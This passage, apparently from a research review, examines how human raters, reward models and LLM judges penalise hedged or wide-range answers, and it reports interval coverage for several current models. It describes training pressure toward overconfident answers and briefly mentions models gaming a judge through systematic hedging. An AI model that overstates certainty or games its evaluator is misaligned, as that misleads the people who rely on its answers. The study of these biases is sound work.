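| 6. Baseball hits, human advisor | 90% | 31.1% | 35.4% | yes |
| 7. Baseball hits | 90% | 30.1% | 32.4% | no |
| 8. Football points | 75% | 35.3% | 39.1% | yes |
| 9. Football points | 75% | 30.4% | 33.1% | yes |
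| 10. Football points, movement toward advice | 75% | 0.30 | 0.32 | no |
| 11. COVID-19 deaths, movement toward advice | 95% | 0.48 | 0.52 | yes |
| 12. Other people's preferences | 75% | 34.8% | 40.6% | yes |
| 12. Other people's preferences | 95% | 34.8% | 40.8% | yes |

Participants followed advice more when it included an interval in 11 of the 12 studies, and the increase was significant in seven. In the sports studies, it averaged about 3 percentage points. The effect is small, and most participants still preferred their own forecast, but there was no sign that intervals made them follow advice less, as we would expect if people generally disliked uncertainty.

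This may be partly because an interval makes an advisor seem more competent. In the twelfth study, participants rated the accuracy of the advisor's predictions at 5.37 out of 9 without an interval, 5.67 with a 75% interval and 5.77 with a 95% interval, although the best guesses were the same.

The seventh study gave some participants good advice and others deliberately poor advice. Those given good advice followed it more often, but including an interval made both groups more likely to follow the advice, by about the same amount. A rater who rewards an answer for including a range may therefore encourage ranges without encouraging accurate ones.

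### Why the results differ

Participants in the 2023 studies could accept the advice without giving up any precision, because they always saw a best guess alongside the interval and submitted only that number. But in the United Nations question, each answer was only a range, and the midpoint of the wide range, 175, was a worse guess than the midpoint of the narrow one, 145. An assistant might therefore lose less approval by saying "most likely 14 weeks, and 90% likely to be between 8 and 20" than by saying only "8 to 20 weeks".

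Participants in 2018 accepted a range of 197 to 217 points without a best guess, so the lack of one is not enough to make people reject a range. Width probably matters too, since the upper bound of that range is only 10% above the lower one, whereas the upper bound of 50–300 is six times the lower one. Gaertig and Simmons similarly suggest that people value intervals as long as they are not too narrow or too wide to be informative.

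The results fit this account loosely. The baseball intervals were the widest relative to what they predicted, spanning 18 hits when a typical game has about 17. Adding them changed advice-following by −1 to 4 percentage points, while adding intervals in basketball raised it by 3 to 7 points. The sports differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The twelfth study tested width more directly, and participants followed advice with 75% and 95% intervals almost equally often. In one example, the advisor guessed that 56 of 100 people preferred politics to sports, with an interval of either 50–62 or 46–66. But the wider interval also came with higher stated confidence, which may have made up for its width. A rater comparing 11 to 12 weeks with 8 to 20 weeks, both at 90%, sees no higher confidence for the wider range. The 2023 studies did not compare intervals of different widths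 at the same stated confidence.

An advisor's manner explains some of the remaining disagreement. An advisor can say "I am not sure" about a precise prediction, or confidently give a 57% chance. The 2018 participants disliked advisors who sounded doubtful but accepted stated chances, so a model could lose approval for sounding hesitant without losing any for giving a range. Their choices are harder to reconcile with those of the students who preferred the overconfident financial advisor, because both groups compared stated probabilities. The students were choosing someone to hire, so they may have treated confidence as evidence of skill.

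Following advice also differs from judging which answer is better. An interval lets people check their own forecast, and this seems to account for much of its effect in the 2023 studies. In the twelfth study, when a participant's own guess lay outside the 95% interval, seeing the interval raised the rate of following the advice from 36% to 46%. When the guess lay inside, the rate went from 32% to 28%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the COVID-19 study, participants whose guess lay inside the interval moved significantly less toward the advice when they could see the interval.

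Seeing an interval can persuade people that their own forecast is implausible, or reassure them that it is good enough. Neither effect is a preference for wide answers over narrow ones. A rater who has no idea how long a renovation takes has no forecast to check, and may instead compare the answers by how useful they look.

The kind of question may matter too. In a conference talk, Rude (2023) contrasted the evidence for overconfident experts with the evidence for ranges, and asked whether the difference depends on how people perceive the uncertainty. Psychologists distinguish uncertainty about facts that somebody could know from uncertainty about chance events. The number of United Nations members was on record, so a range of 50–300 revealed ignorance. Nobody could know the score of a future basketball game, so a range could show that the advisor understood the sport. A renovation involves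 both kinds of uncertainty, since a good builder knows how long plastering takes but not whether a delivery will arrive late.

Raters may also differ in how they judge confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) report that people inclined to reflective thinking see moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seems highly certain. Advisors who made several predictions also seemed more expert when their confidence varied between predictions, even if it was lower on average. A user who asks about many jobs could notice that an assistant gives narrow ranges for new windows and wide ones for basements, but a rater comparing two answers about a single renovation can't see that pattern.

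## What changes when people see the outcomes

If confident, narrow answers have an advantage because people judge them before learning the outcome, that advantage should shrink once people learn it. Psychologists have tested this by revealing the truth and asking participants to judge the speaker again. Most of their experiments varied how sure the speaker sounded, and fewer compared narrow ranges with wide ones.

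### Witnesses whose errors come to light

In the first experiment of *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues had 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or openly uncertain, and in half of the versions also made an error, claiming that a thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, reports that students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no error, and less credible when there was one.

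In the second experiment, 103 participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident and an unconfident witness. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. The errors were not about the accident, so participants seem to have used them to judge how far to trust each witness's confidence in general.

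MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found in 2008 that an error does less harm to a speaker's credibility if the speaker had good grounds for being sure. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, repeated one of their experiments online and added a reversed version. Participants read statements from two witnesses who disagreed about which car was at fault. Both witnesses identified the same man as the passenger, but only one was confident about it. In the repeated experiment, participants learned that both witnesses had picked the wrong man, and then that the passenger had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver. In the reversed version, both witnesses had picked the right man, but security footage showed that neither could have seen his face. The table shows how many participants believed the confident witness over the unconfident one.

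| Identification | At first | After learning the outcome | After learning the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with good evidence (108 people) | 63% | 22% | 63% |
| Right, with poor evidence (109 people) | 65% | 74% | 49% |

Seeing the outcome reversed people's preference for confidence, as the timing argument predicts. But information about the evidence also changed their minds, and a listener can often get that before the outcome is known. If an assistant explains why it expects 11 to 12 weeks, a rater can check its reasons when rating the answer, but only if they know enough about building to tell a good reason from one that only sounds plausible.

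Noticing that someone's confidence doesn't match their accuracy also takes effort. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* compared adults with children aged five and six, using a design described in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*. Two witnesses were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other was confident only when right. Adults later believed the witness who had been confident only when right, while children believed the one who was always confident. Adults who had to do another task at the same time made the same choice as the children. Raters who hurry through many comparisons may behave more like these distracted adults.

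### Advisors with and without feedback

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied the feedback. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, received advice from fictional advisors and could then revise their guesses. For each photograph, an advisor named a single ten-pound range, such as 160 to 169 pounds, with a confidence that averaged either 95% or 30%. Some advisors were right on five photographs in a row and others were wrong on all five. The ranges were always equally wide, so the experiments tested stated confidence and not sharpness.

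In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of these five photographs. Confidence raised the average credibility rating of accurate advisors from 3.67 to 4.00 but lowered that of inaccurate advisors from 2.84 to 2.23.

The second study had 377 participants. One group learned after each photograph how close the advisor had been, another never learned, and a third could pay for the information. The table shows how far participants moved toward the advice, on the same 0-to-1 scale that Gaertig and Simmons used.

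| Feedback on the advisor | Confident advisor | Unconfident advisor | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | no |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | yes |
| For a fee | 0.77 | 0.54 | yes |

Without feedback, participants followed confident advisors much more closely and rated them as more credible, whether or not the advisors were right. With free feedback, confident advisors' advantage in influence fell from 0.33 to 0.09, and those who were wrong received the lowest credibility ratings. This comparison is the most direct support for the timing argument because both groups got the same advice and only the feedback differed.

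Participants who had to pay for feedback were less likely to buy it when their advisor was confident. Feedback on one photograph cost one lottery ticket, and an accurate guess could earn at most two. Of the participants with an unconfident advisor, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident advisor. The calculation for the renovation assistant assumed a fixed chance that someone checks the outcome. If people check less when an answer sounds surer, overconfidence is rewarded even more than that calculation suggests.

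Among participants who never bought feedback, confident advisors had about twice the influence of unconfident ones (0.83 against 0.42), but confidence made no difference among those who did buy it. Participants chose whether to buy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they trusted advisors to begin with.

The inaccurate advisors were also unusually easy to catch. An honest advisor with 95% confidence would miss five times in a row in only about one in three million sets of five. But if the outcomes are independent, an assistant whose 90% ranges contain the truth 65% of the time would still get at least four out of five right 43% of the time, and a user who saw that record would have little reason to complain.

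Competition between advisors might also make people more forgiving. *Being An Expert Doesn’t Make You Look Like An Expert. This Does* (2011) quotes a New Scientist report on Moore's experiment, in which volunteers with four rival advisors preferred confident sources enough to overlook a poor track record. Sah and colleagues' participants each had only one advisor, so they could not leave a modest advisor for a more confident one.

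### Judging a range after the event

In the first experiment of *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018), 250 people read forecasts of how far lava would flow from a volcano. One geologist predicted 25 to 35 km and another 5 to 55 km. Before the eruption, 87% thought the geologist with the narrow range used the more advanced prediction models. Participants then learned how far the lava had flowed and rated each forecast from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct). When the lava reached 45 km, the narrow range scored 3.24 and the wide one 5.31. At 65 km both ranges missed, but the wide one still scored higher, 4.11 to 2.31.

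This reversal shows that a narrow range can look like a sign of skill before the outcome and a mistake afterward. It doesn't prove that participants stopped admiring the first geologist, because they answered different questions before and after the eruption.

Whether the outcome fell within the range mattered more than how far it was from the center. Participants rated the wide range about the same whether the lava stopped at 45 km or at 55 km, the upper bound. In another experiment, the narrow forecast's best guess was closer to the truth than the wide forecast's, but participants still rated the narrow forecast as less correct, at 3.2 to 3.7 compared with 4.7 to 5.0 for the wide one.

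The interval score also gives a range the same score wherever the outcome falls inside it, but it penalizes a miss five times as heavily at 90% confidence as at 50%. In an experiment with 248 participants, people made little allowance for the stated confidence. One geologist gave a 50% chance that a flood would extend 4 to 7 km, while another gave a 90% chance of 2 to 9 km. The flood always ended outside the narrow range but within the wide one or at its edge. Participants rated the narrow forecast 3.17 on average and the wide one 6.06, although an honest 50% interval should miss half the time.

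Raters who judge an estimate by a single outcome and ignore its stated confidence could push a model toward ranges that are too wide, because an honest "12 to 16 weeks, with about 40% confidence" would look wrong to them more often than not.

These results seem to conflict with the answers to Yaniv and Foster's United Nations question, where most people preferred a narrow range even after learning that it had missed. The size of the miss may explain some of the difference, because the narrow range missed by only 6% of the true value in the United Nations question and by at least 22% in the lava question. Participants favored the wide range for the lava, and at 90% confidence it would also have the better interval score. The wording probably matters too, because Yaniv and Foster asked which estimate was better, while Teigen and colleagues asked how correct each one was. In preference training,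 raters normally choose the better answer, so they might keep choosing a narrow range after a near miss.

Trust in future forecasts depended on how close the outcome came to the prediction. In another experiment, 180 students compared a hydrologist who predicted that a lake would rise by 40 cm with one who predicted a rise of 20 to 60 cm. The students rated each hydrologist's expertise and how much they would trust that hydrologist's future forecasts, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

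| Actual rise | Single number (40 cm) | Range (20–60 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 6.18 | 5.18 |
| 50 cm | 5.06 | 4.90 |
| 60 cm | 4.47 | 5.10 |
| 70 cm | 3.65 | 4.25 |

The precise forecaster gained the most from being exactly right and lost the most from being far off. Averaged over the four outcomes, the precise forecaster and the one who gave a range did about equally well. A forecaster who is usually close could still gain by leaving out the range, even when listeners see every outcome.

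### Relying on a language model

People rely heavily on confident language models when they get no feedback. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers of each pair: English and French, English and German, and English and Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's", then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

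Participants also relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than they did in English. Hedges are more common in Japanese, so readers may treat them as politeness rather than doubt. A model that hedges more in Japanese would not necessarily make its users more careful. Participants never saw whether an answer was right, so these figures describe only first impressions.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues added feedback by turning a similar task into a 50-round game. In each round, an AI agent called Marvin named a country's capital in confident or doubtful wording. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. Participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for choosing to look it up. They got feedback on their decision after every round.

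Each version of the game had 25 participants. In the calibrated version, Marvin sounded confident only when right. In the first 20 rounds, five wrong answers sounded confident in the overconfident version, and five correct answers sounded doubtful in the underconfident version. Marvin's wording matched its accuracy for the last 30 rounds of these two versions. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

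| Marvin's wording in the first 20 rounds | First 20 rounds | Last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

Participants in the calibrated version averaged 97% over the whole game. Early underconfidence hurt performance more than early overconfidence at first, but people recovered from it almost completely. After early overconfidence, they still made about four fewer correct decisions in the last 30. Participants who had seen confident errors relied on doubtful answers 9% of the time, even though every doubtful answer in their game was wrong. People in a separate test without feedback did so 3% of the time. The exact percentages are uncertain because the groups were small and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying.

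During the first 20 rounds, participants in the overconfident version relied on 73% of the confident wrong answers. About two thirds of Marvin's confident answers in those rounds were right, so relying on one gained a third of a point on average, while looking it up gained nothing. Someone who knew Marvin's exact error rate should have relied on every confident answer. Looking them all up would have been better only if each wrong answer had lost them more than two points.

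Feedback therefore doesn't necessarily stop users from rewarding overconfidence. Users who see every outcome may still choose a confident assistant if its errors do them little harm, but a homeowner who has given notice on a lease faces a much larger penalty for an error than Marvin's players did.

### One outcome or a track record

Participants saw one outcome in the lava experiment and up to five in the weight-guessing experiments, while Marvin's players saw 50. Only the longer records provide much evidence about whether a source's stated confidence is justified.

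When a question is about the future, raters of AI answers probably see neither the outcome nor the model's track record. Zhou and colleagues describe preference data as comparisons between pairs of texts, and a rater can compare two answers about a renovation long before it ends. A rater who looks up a known answer gets, at best, feedback on that one answer. To see a track record, raters would need the developer to show them how the same model's earlier estimates turned out.

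### Learning from one's own outcomes

Feedback could also help estimators improve. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* describes an early experiment in which participants answered 35 general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence. After the first five questions, half of the participants learned which of their answers were right. About half of those answers were wrong, and the participants who received this feedback were less overconfident on the remaining 30 questions.

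Experiments with doctors have had mixed results. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, 125 Dutch interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, with or without feedback, and then another 10 without it. Confidence explained 5% of the variation in accuracy among interns who had received no feedback, 12% among those told whether they were right, and 19% among those who also got an explanation. The interns' diagnoses improved too, so they may have learned more about X-rays than about their own uncertainty.

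*Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* found no overall improvement in calibration from feedback among 69 residents. Those who received feedback were about as overconfident as the others on cases they got wrong, and more underconfident on cases they got right. Feedback seems to have made them more cautious without helping them tell their correct diagnoses from their incorrect ones.

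People may learn more from a summary of many answers than from separate corrections. *Thinking without knowing* describes a method in which researchers show people a graph of how often they were right at each level of confidence. Someone might learn that they were right only 85% of the time when they claimed to be certain. Similar feedback reduced overconfidence in several earlier studies.

All these experiments concerned confidence in a particular answer, and the evidence on ranges is less encouraging. *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* notes that frequent feedback ought to correct overprecision, but that overprecision persists, which suggests the correction is incomplete. Over two decades of quarterly outcomes, the US Department of Agriculture's livestock price ranges missed the actual price more than half the time, though the forecasters had no stated confidence level to aim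 for.

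## What preference data and reward models favor

Few participants in these experiments were rating AI answers for use in training. Researchers have also looked for a bias against uncertainty in the training pipeline, examining raters' labels, the reward models trained on those labels, and the language models used as judges in place of people. In most of these audits, answers that express doubt score lower even when they are right. But almost all the tests vary hedging words rather than the width of a range.

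### Errors that raters overlook

Raters miss more errors when an answer sounds assertive. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some responses, they gave the model a hidden instruction to sound authoritative, and for others, to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked whether each response contained a factual error, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a subset of the responses themselves.

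| Tone requested | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative responses contained the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. Crowdworkers flagged about one authoritative response for every eleven that the researchers flagged, compared with more than one for every two among cautious responses.

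The ratios are approximate because, as the researchers acknowledge, their own labels were not strictly unbiased. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The figures exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction.

Unlike someone rating a renovation estimate, these crowdworkers could look up many of the facts, yet they still missed most of the errors in confident answers.

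Factual errors also had little influence on overall scores. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers score 900 responses from 1 to 5 and another group mark the errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. When the researchers varied the tone, more assertive responses tended to get higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Assertiveness may have raised the scores, or better responses may have sounded more assertive.

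Hedging can also lower users' approval of a model's wrong replies. The user study *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges only to an AI's wrong replies. Users' acceptance of those replies fell from 59% to 34%, and their estimates of the replies' chance of being correct fell by 17 points. Acceptance of correct replies barely changed.

The hedges therefore helped users. But if raters react the same way, they will rate a model that admits doubt about a wrong reply lower than one that makes the same mistake confidently.

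### Hedges and boasts in preference data

Zhou and colleagues looked for this bias in four public preference datasets. They counted hedges, such as "I think", and boosters, such as "I'm certain", in the texts that raters chose and rejected. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, while boosters appeared in 2.72% and 2.95%. So raters chose about 47% of the texts with hedges and 48% of those with boosters.

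In pairwise comparisons, Zhou and colleagues found that raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with boosters. They chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than boosted text. The raters were therefore biased against hedges rather than in favor of boosters.

An answer can seem confident without stressing its certainty. When Zhou and colleagues showed people only the opening words of an answer, participants relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those that stressed certainty. A model can therefore gain approval just by leaving out expressions of uncertainty. Readers may likewise assume that an estimate of "11 to 12 weeks" is well founded, even though it is stated plainly.

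The counts don't prove that raters disliked the hedging itself. A response that opens with "I'm not sure" may also be less accurate or complete, and Zhou and colleagues did not compare versions of the same answer with and without the hedge.

The difference is also small, but training can magnify it. A 47–53 split corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12. If τ is 0.1 and the reference model gives both versions equally often, the formula for the best trained distribution gives odds of about 3 to 1 against the hedged answer.

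The guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a preference dataset, tell annotators that if a question has no definitive answer, they should prefer the response that expresses uncertainty. That rule would favor a range over "exactly 12 weeks", but it wouldn't help a rater choose between 11 to 12 weeks and 8 to 20 weeks, since both ranges express some uncertainty.

### From labels to reward models

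Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant trained on these datasets. They paired questions about the capitals of various countries with openings such as "I think it's", leaving out the answer. The model gave plain openings an average reward of 4.03, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

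That is far more extreme than the nearly even split in the labels. The test probably exaggerates the bias, because an opening without an answer looks nothing like the complete responses the reward model was trained on.

The same researchers compared language models at different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version trained only to follow instructions used more hedges than boosters, while the RLHF version did the opposite. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base models and its chat models, which had both instruction tuning and RLHF.

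This may seem odd, because neither the raters nor the reward model preferred boosters to plain statements. A possible explanation is that most of the prompts asked the model to say how certain it was. A model that has to state its certainty will get a higher reward for a booster (0.82) than for a hedge (−1.86).

Hosking and colleagues found a similar pattern in another pair of models. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which its developer fine-tuned on preference scores using a different method. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the two models' training was not directly comparable.

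### Five reward models and a hedged answer

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on complete answers. They used the OpenAssistant model, which they call DeBERTa, and four newer ones, three from the Skywork family and one from AllenAI. The questions came from four datasets covering general knowledge, academic subjects, reasoning and school mathematics. They wrote each answer twice, once stated directly and once beginning with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

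They argue that a reward model that is capable at the task should rank the four kinds of answer as follows:

r(right, direct) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct)

Hedging makes a right answer less useful and a wrong one less misleading, so an ideal rater would prefer the direct version of a right answer and the hedged version of a wrong one. A rater who can't tell whether an answer is right can't apply this rule, and may always prefer the direct version.

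The reward models largely behaved like such a rater. The first two columns of the table average the results from the four datasets.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost by hedging the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
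| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |

All five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones overall. Across individual datasets, the only exception was AllenAI's model, which preferred the hedged version 63% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong answers.

Hedging a right answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Three of the five models then scored a direct wrong answer higher than the hedged right one more than half the time. A language model trained on these rewards would often get a higher score for a confident wrong answer than for a hedged right one.

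Newer reward models were more biased than DeBERTa, the oldest. DeBERTa may have penalized hedges less because it distinguished less clearly between answers of any kind. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, it picked the best response only 26% of the time, while the others did so 70% to 89% of the time.

The penalty for hedging was also nearly the same whether or not the reward model could identify the right answer. On MMLU, a test of academic subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the right answer higher than the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it could identify that answer, and 98.6% of the time when it could not. The difference would have been much larger if the model had penalized only unnecessary hedges.

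### Removing the penalty for hedging

Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining the reward models. A reward model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an activation, and its last layer computes the reward from that list. The researchers collected activations for direct and hedged answers with the same content, subtracted the average for direct answers from the average for hedged ones, and rescaled the result to length 1. The result, p, is the direction in which hedging shifts the activation on average.

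They then removed that direction from the activation h of each new answer before the last layer computed the reward:

h_new = h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h measures how far the activation extends in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of this to remove. Setting α to 1 removes all of it. For example, if the activation were (3, 4) and the hedging direction were (1, 0), the repaired activation would be (0, 4). The second number, which might reflect whether the answer is right, would stay the same.

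After the repair, the average accuracy loss from hedging the right answer fell from 22.6 points to about zero. Hedged wrong answers beat direct wrong ones in 60% to 70% of comparisons for the four newer models and in 46% for DeBERTa.

The repaired models became more selective about when they favored direct answers, rather than simply favoring hedges. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the right answer 65% of the time when it could identify that answer, but only 34% of the time when it could not. Skywork-Qwen-8B also became more selective, but it still favored directness by 61% to 39% on mathematics questions it got wrong.

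The repair did little damage elsewhere. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, although the repair changed which response a reward model preferred in 257 cases. GPT-5.1, a language model, rated how much uncertainty these responses expressed on a scale from 1 to 10. It gave the newly preferred responses an average of 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40, a modest shift toward uncertainty.

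Explicit confidence labels were harder to correct. The researchers adapted a test by Leng and colleagues, adding "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the right answer. On questions where a reward model could identify the right answer, they measured whether it scored that answer higher when the stated confidence was higher. The correlation ranged from 0.00 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

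Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered it for Skywork-Llama-8B from 0.35 to 0.13. In Skywork-Llama-8B, these directions apparently carried information about whether it could identify the correct answer. Removing half of them left its correlation at 0.35. A developer would therefore have to adjust the repair for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

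Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the rewards after correcting how they treat hedging, so we don't know whether such a model would hedge in the right places. The method can stop a reward model from penalizing a hedge, but the reward model still has to distinguish justified doubt from unjustified doubt using what it has learned.

### Language models as judges

Developers often ask a language model to judge answers instead of training a separate reward model. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether hedges and boosters change these judges' verdicts. One part contains 823 instructions, each with a right and a wrong response. The table shows how often five judges picked the right response.

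| Judge | Neither response hedged | Only the right response hedged | Only the wrong response hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% |

Every judge was less accurate when the right response contained a hedge and more accurate when the wrong one did. A booster in the right response also reduced accuracy, but by less. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 90.9% with a booster and 88.3% with a hedge. The judges therefore ranked responses in the same order as Zhou and colleagues' reward model, with plain statements first and hedges last.

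A judge's bias against hedged answers can reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers cut its win rate to 22.8%.

The other part of EMBER gave each judge a reference answer and asked whether a response was correct. Even so, some judges accepted fewer correct answers when they were hedged. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form but 47.8% in their hedged form. GPT-4o's acceptance fell from 92.7% to 73.7%, while GPT-4-turbo's rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%.

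Nine human annotators did not show this bias when they judged 100 responses alongside reference answers. Three people judged each version, and the annotators' accuracy was 87.3% for plain and boosted responses and 87.0% for hedged ones.

This suggests that people can ignore a hedge when they know the truth, as the timing argument predicts. But the annotators judged whether a response was correct, not which of two responses they preferred. The lava and United Nations experiments showed that people may answer those two questions differently.

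EMBER's judges are now old, and no known study has repeated it with current models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) suggests that newer judges may be less biased, though it tested for bias related to the order and length of responses. Swapping the order changed 32% of verdicts from the small model Qwen3-1.7B but only 12% to 15% of verdicts from the stronger MiniMax models. Better judges may also treat hedges more fairly, but this result doesn't establish that.

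Developers can also write better instructions for judges. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a method for generating preference data, includes a prompt for judging whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness. The prompt treats unhedged answers as confident. A judge must be able to identify the right answer to make this comparison.

Models can also learn to hedge too much when the reward makes hedging a safe way to avoid errors. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write image captions, includes a penalty to stop them from gaming the judge by hedging systematically. Each caption is allowed a number of uncertain phrases that grows with its length, and every phrase beyond that multiplies the reward by about 0.905. Five extra phrases reduce the reward to about 61% of its original value.

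### Hedges are not ranges

These audits changed only the wording of answers, so they don't show whether a reward model that penalizes hedging would also penalize a wider range.

The evidence applies more directly to an estimate such as "12 to 16 weeks, with about 40% confidence". A reward model that scores expressions of doubt lower could penalize this estimate even if the 40% is accurate.

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study in which raters, reward models or judge models chose between narrow and wide numeric ranges, whether or not they saw the outcome, though such a study may exist elsewhere. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), an audit of preference models, is one of the closest studies found. It includes a test of vagueness, but its vague answers touch on many topics without much detail rather than giving a wide range for one quantity.

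Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, compared more and less specific answers to the same question. Two annotators judged which answer was more specific in each of 200 pairs, and initially agreed on only 68% of them. The researchers used a rule to decide which answer was "preferred", rather than asking people. Under this rule, a right answer beats "I don't know", which beats a wrong answer, and the more specific of two right answers wins.

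In *EUCA* (2021), a study of how to explain AI systems to their users, participants saw a predicted value and a range for quantities such as the price of a house. Some liked the range because it left room to negotiate or gave more certainty than a single number. Others preferred a narrower range or a single number, and one complained that the range "shows too much fluctuation". These are individual comments, so they don't show how common either view is.

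Fein and colleagues' fix would not transfer easily to ranges either. They found the hedging direction by comparing answers with the same content, but two ranges of different widths are different claims. Removing all information about width from the reward model could leave it unable to distinguish a range of 8 to 20 weeks from one of 0 to 500 weeks.

Researchers could test a reward model directly, without raters, by taking one sentence, such as "The renovation will take 8 to 20 weeks, with 90% confidence", and changing only the width of the range around the same midpoint. They could repeat this for predictable jobs, such as new windows, and unpredictable ones, such as basements. If the reward always peaked at the same narrow width, the model would be rewarding sharpness however predictable the job was. If the peak moved to wider ranges for basements, the model would have learned something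 about honest uncertainty.

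## How often models' stated ranges contain the truth

Researchers can measure coverage without raters by asking a model for ranges, waiting for the outcomes and counting how many ranges contain the true value. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) did this with 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, such as how far the world's silver supply would fall short of demand in 2025 (the answer was 117.6 million ounces). Eleven models gave 90% intervals, and none reached 90% coverage. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, at 79.1%.

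The questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles before answering. The table shows coverage for eight of the models.

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
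| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges missed the truth twice as often as they should have, and DeepSeek v3.2's missed nearly four times as often. With 1,000 independent questions, chance would shift a result by only about 2.5 percentage points either way. This is far too little to explain the shortfall, though it could explain which of Grok 4 and GPT-5.4 ranked higher. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than their predecessors.

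Some of the questions were easier than real forecasts. One asked how many deaths officials had confirmed by October 2025 in the Air India crash of that June, and models could find most of the answer with a news search. Coverage was about 86% when models searched once but 65% when they searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko think this is because models search more on harder questions, so coverage on truly uncertain quantities is probably below the overall figures.

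### Wider, but not wide enough

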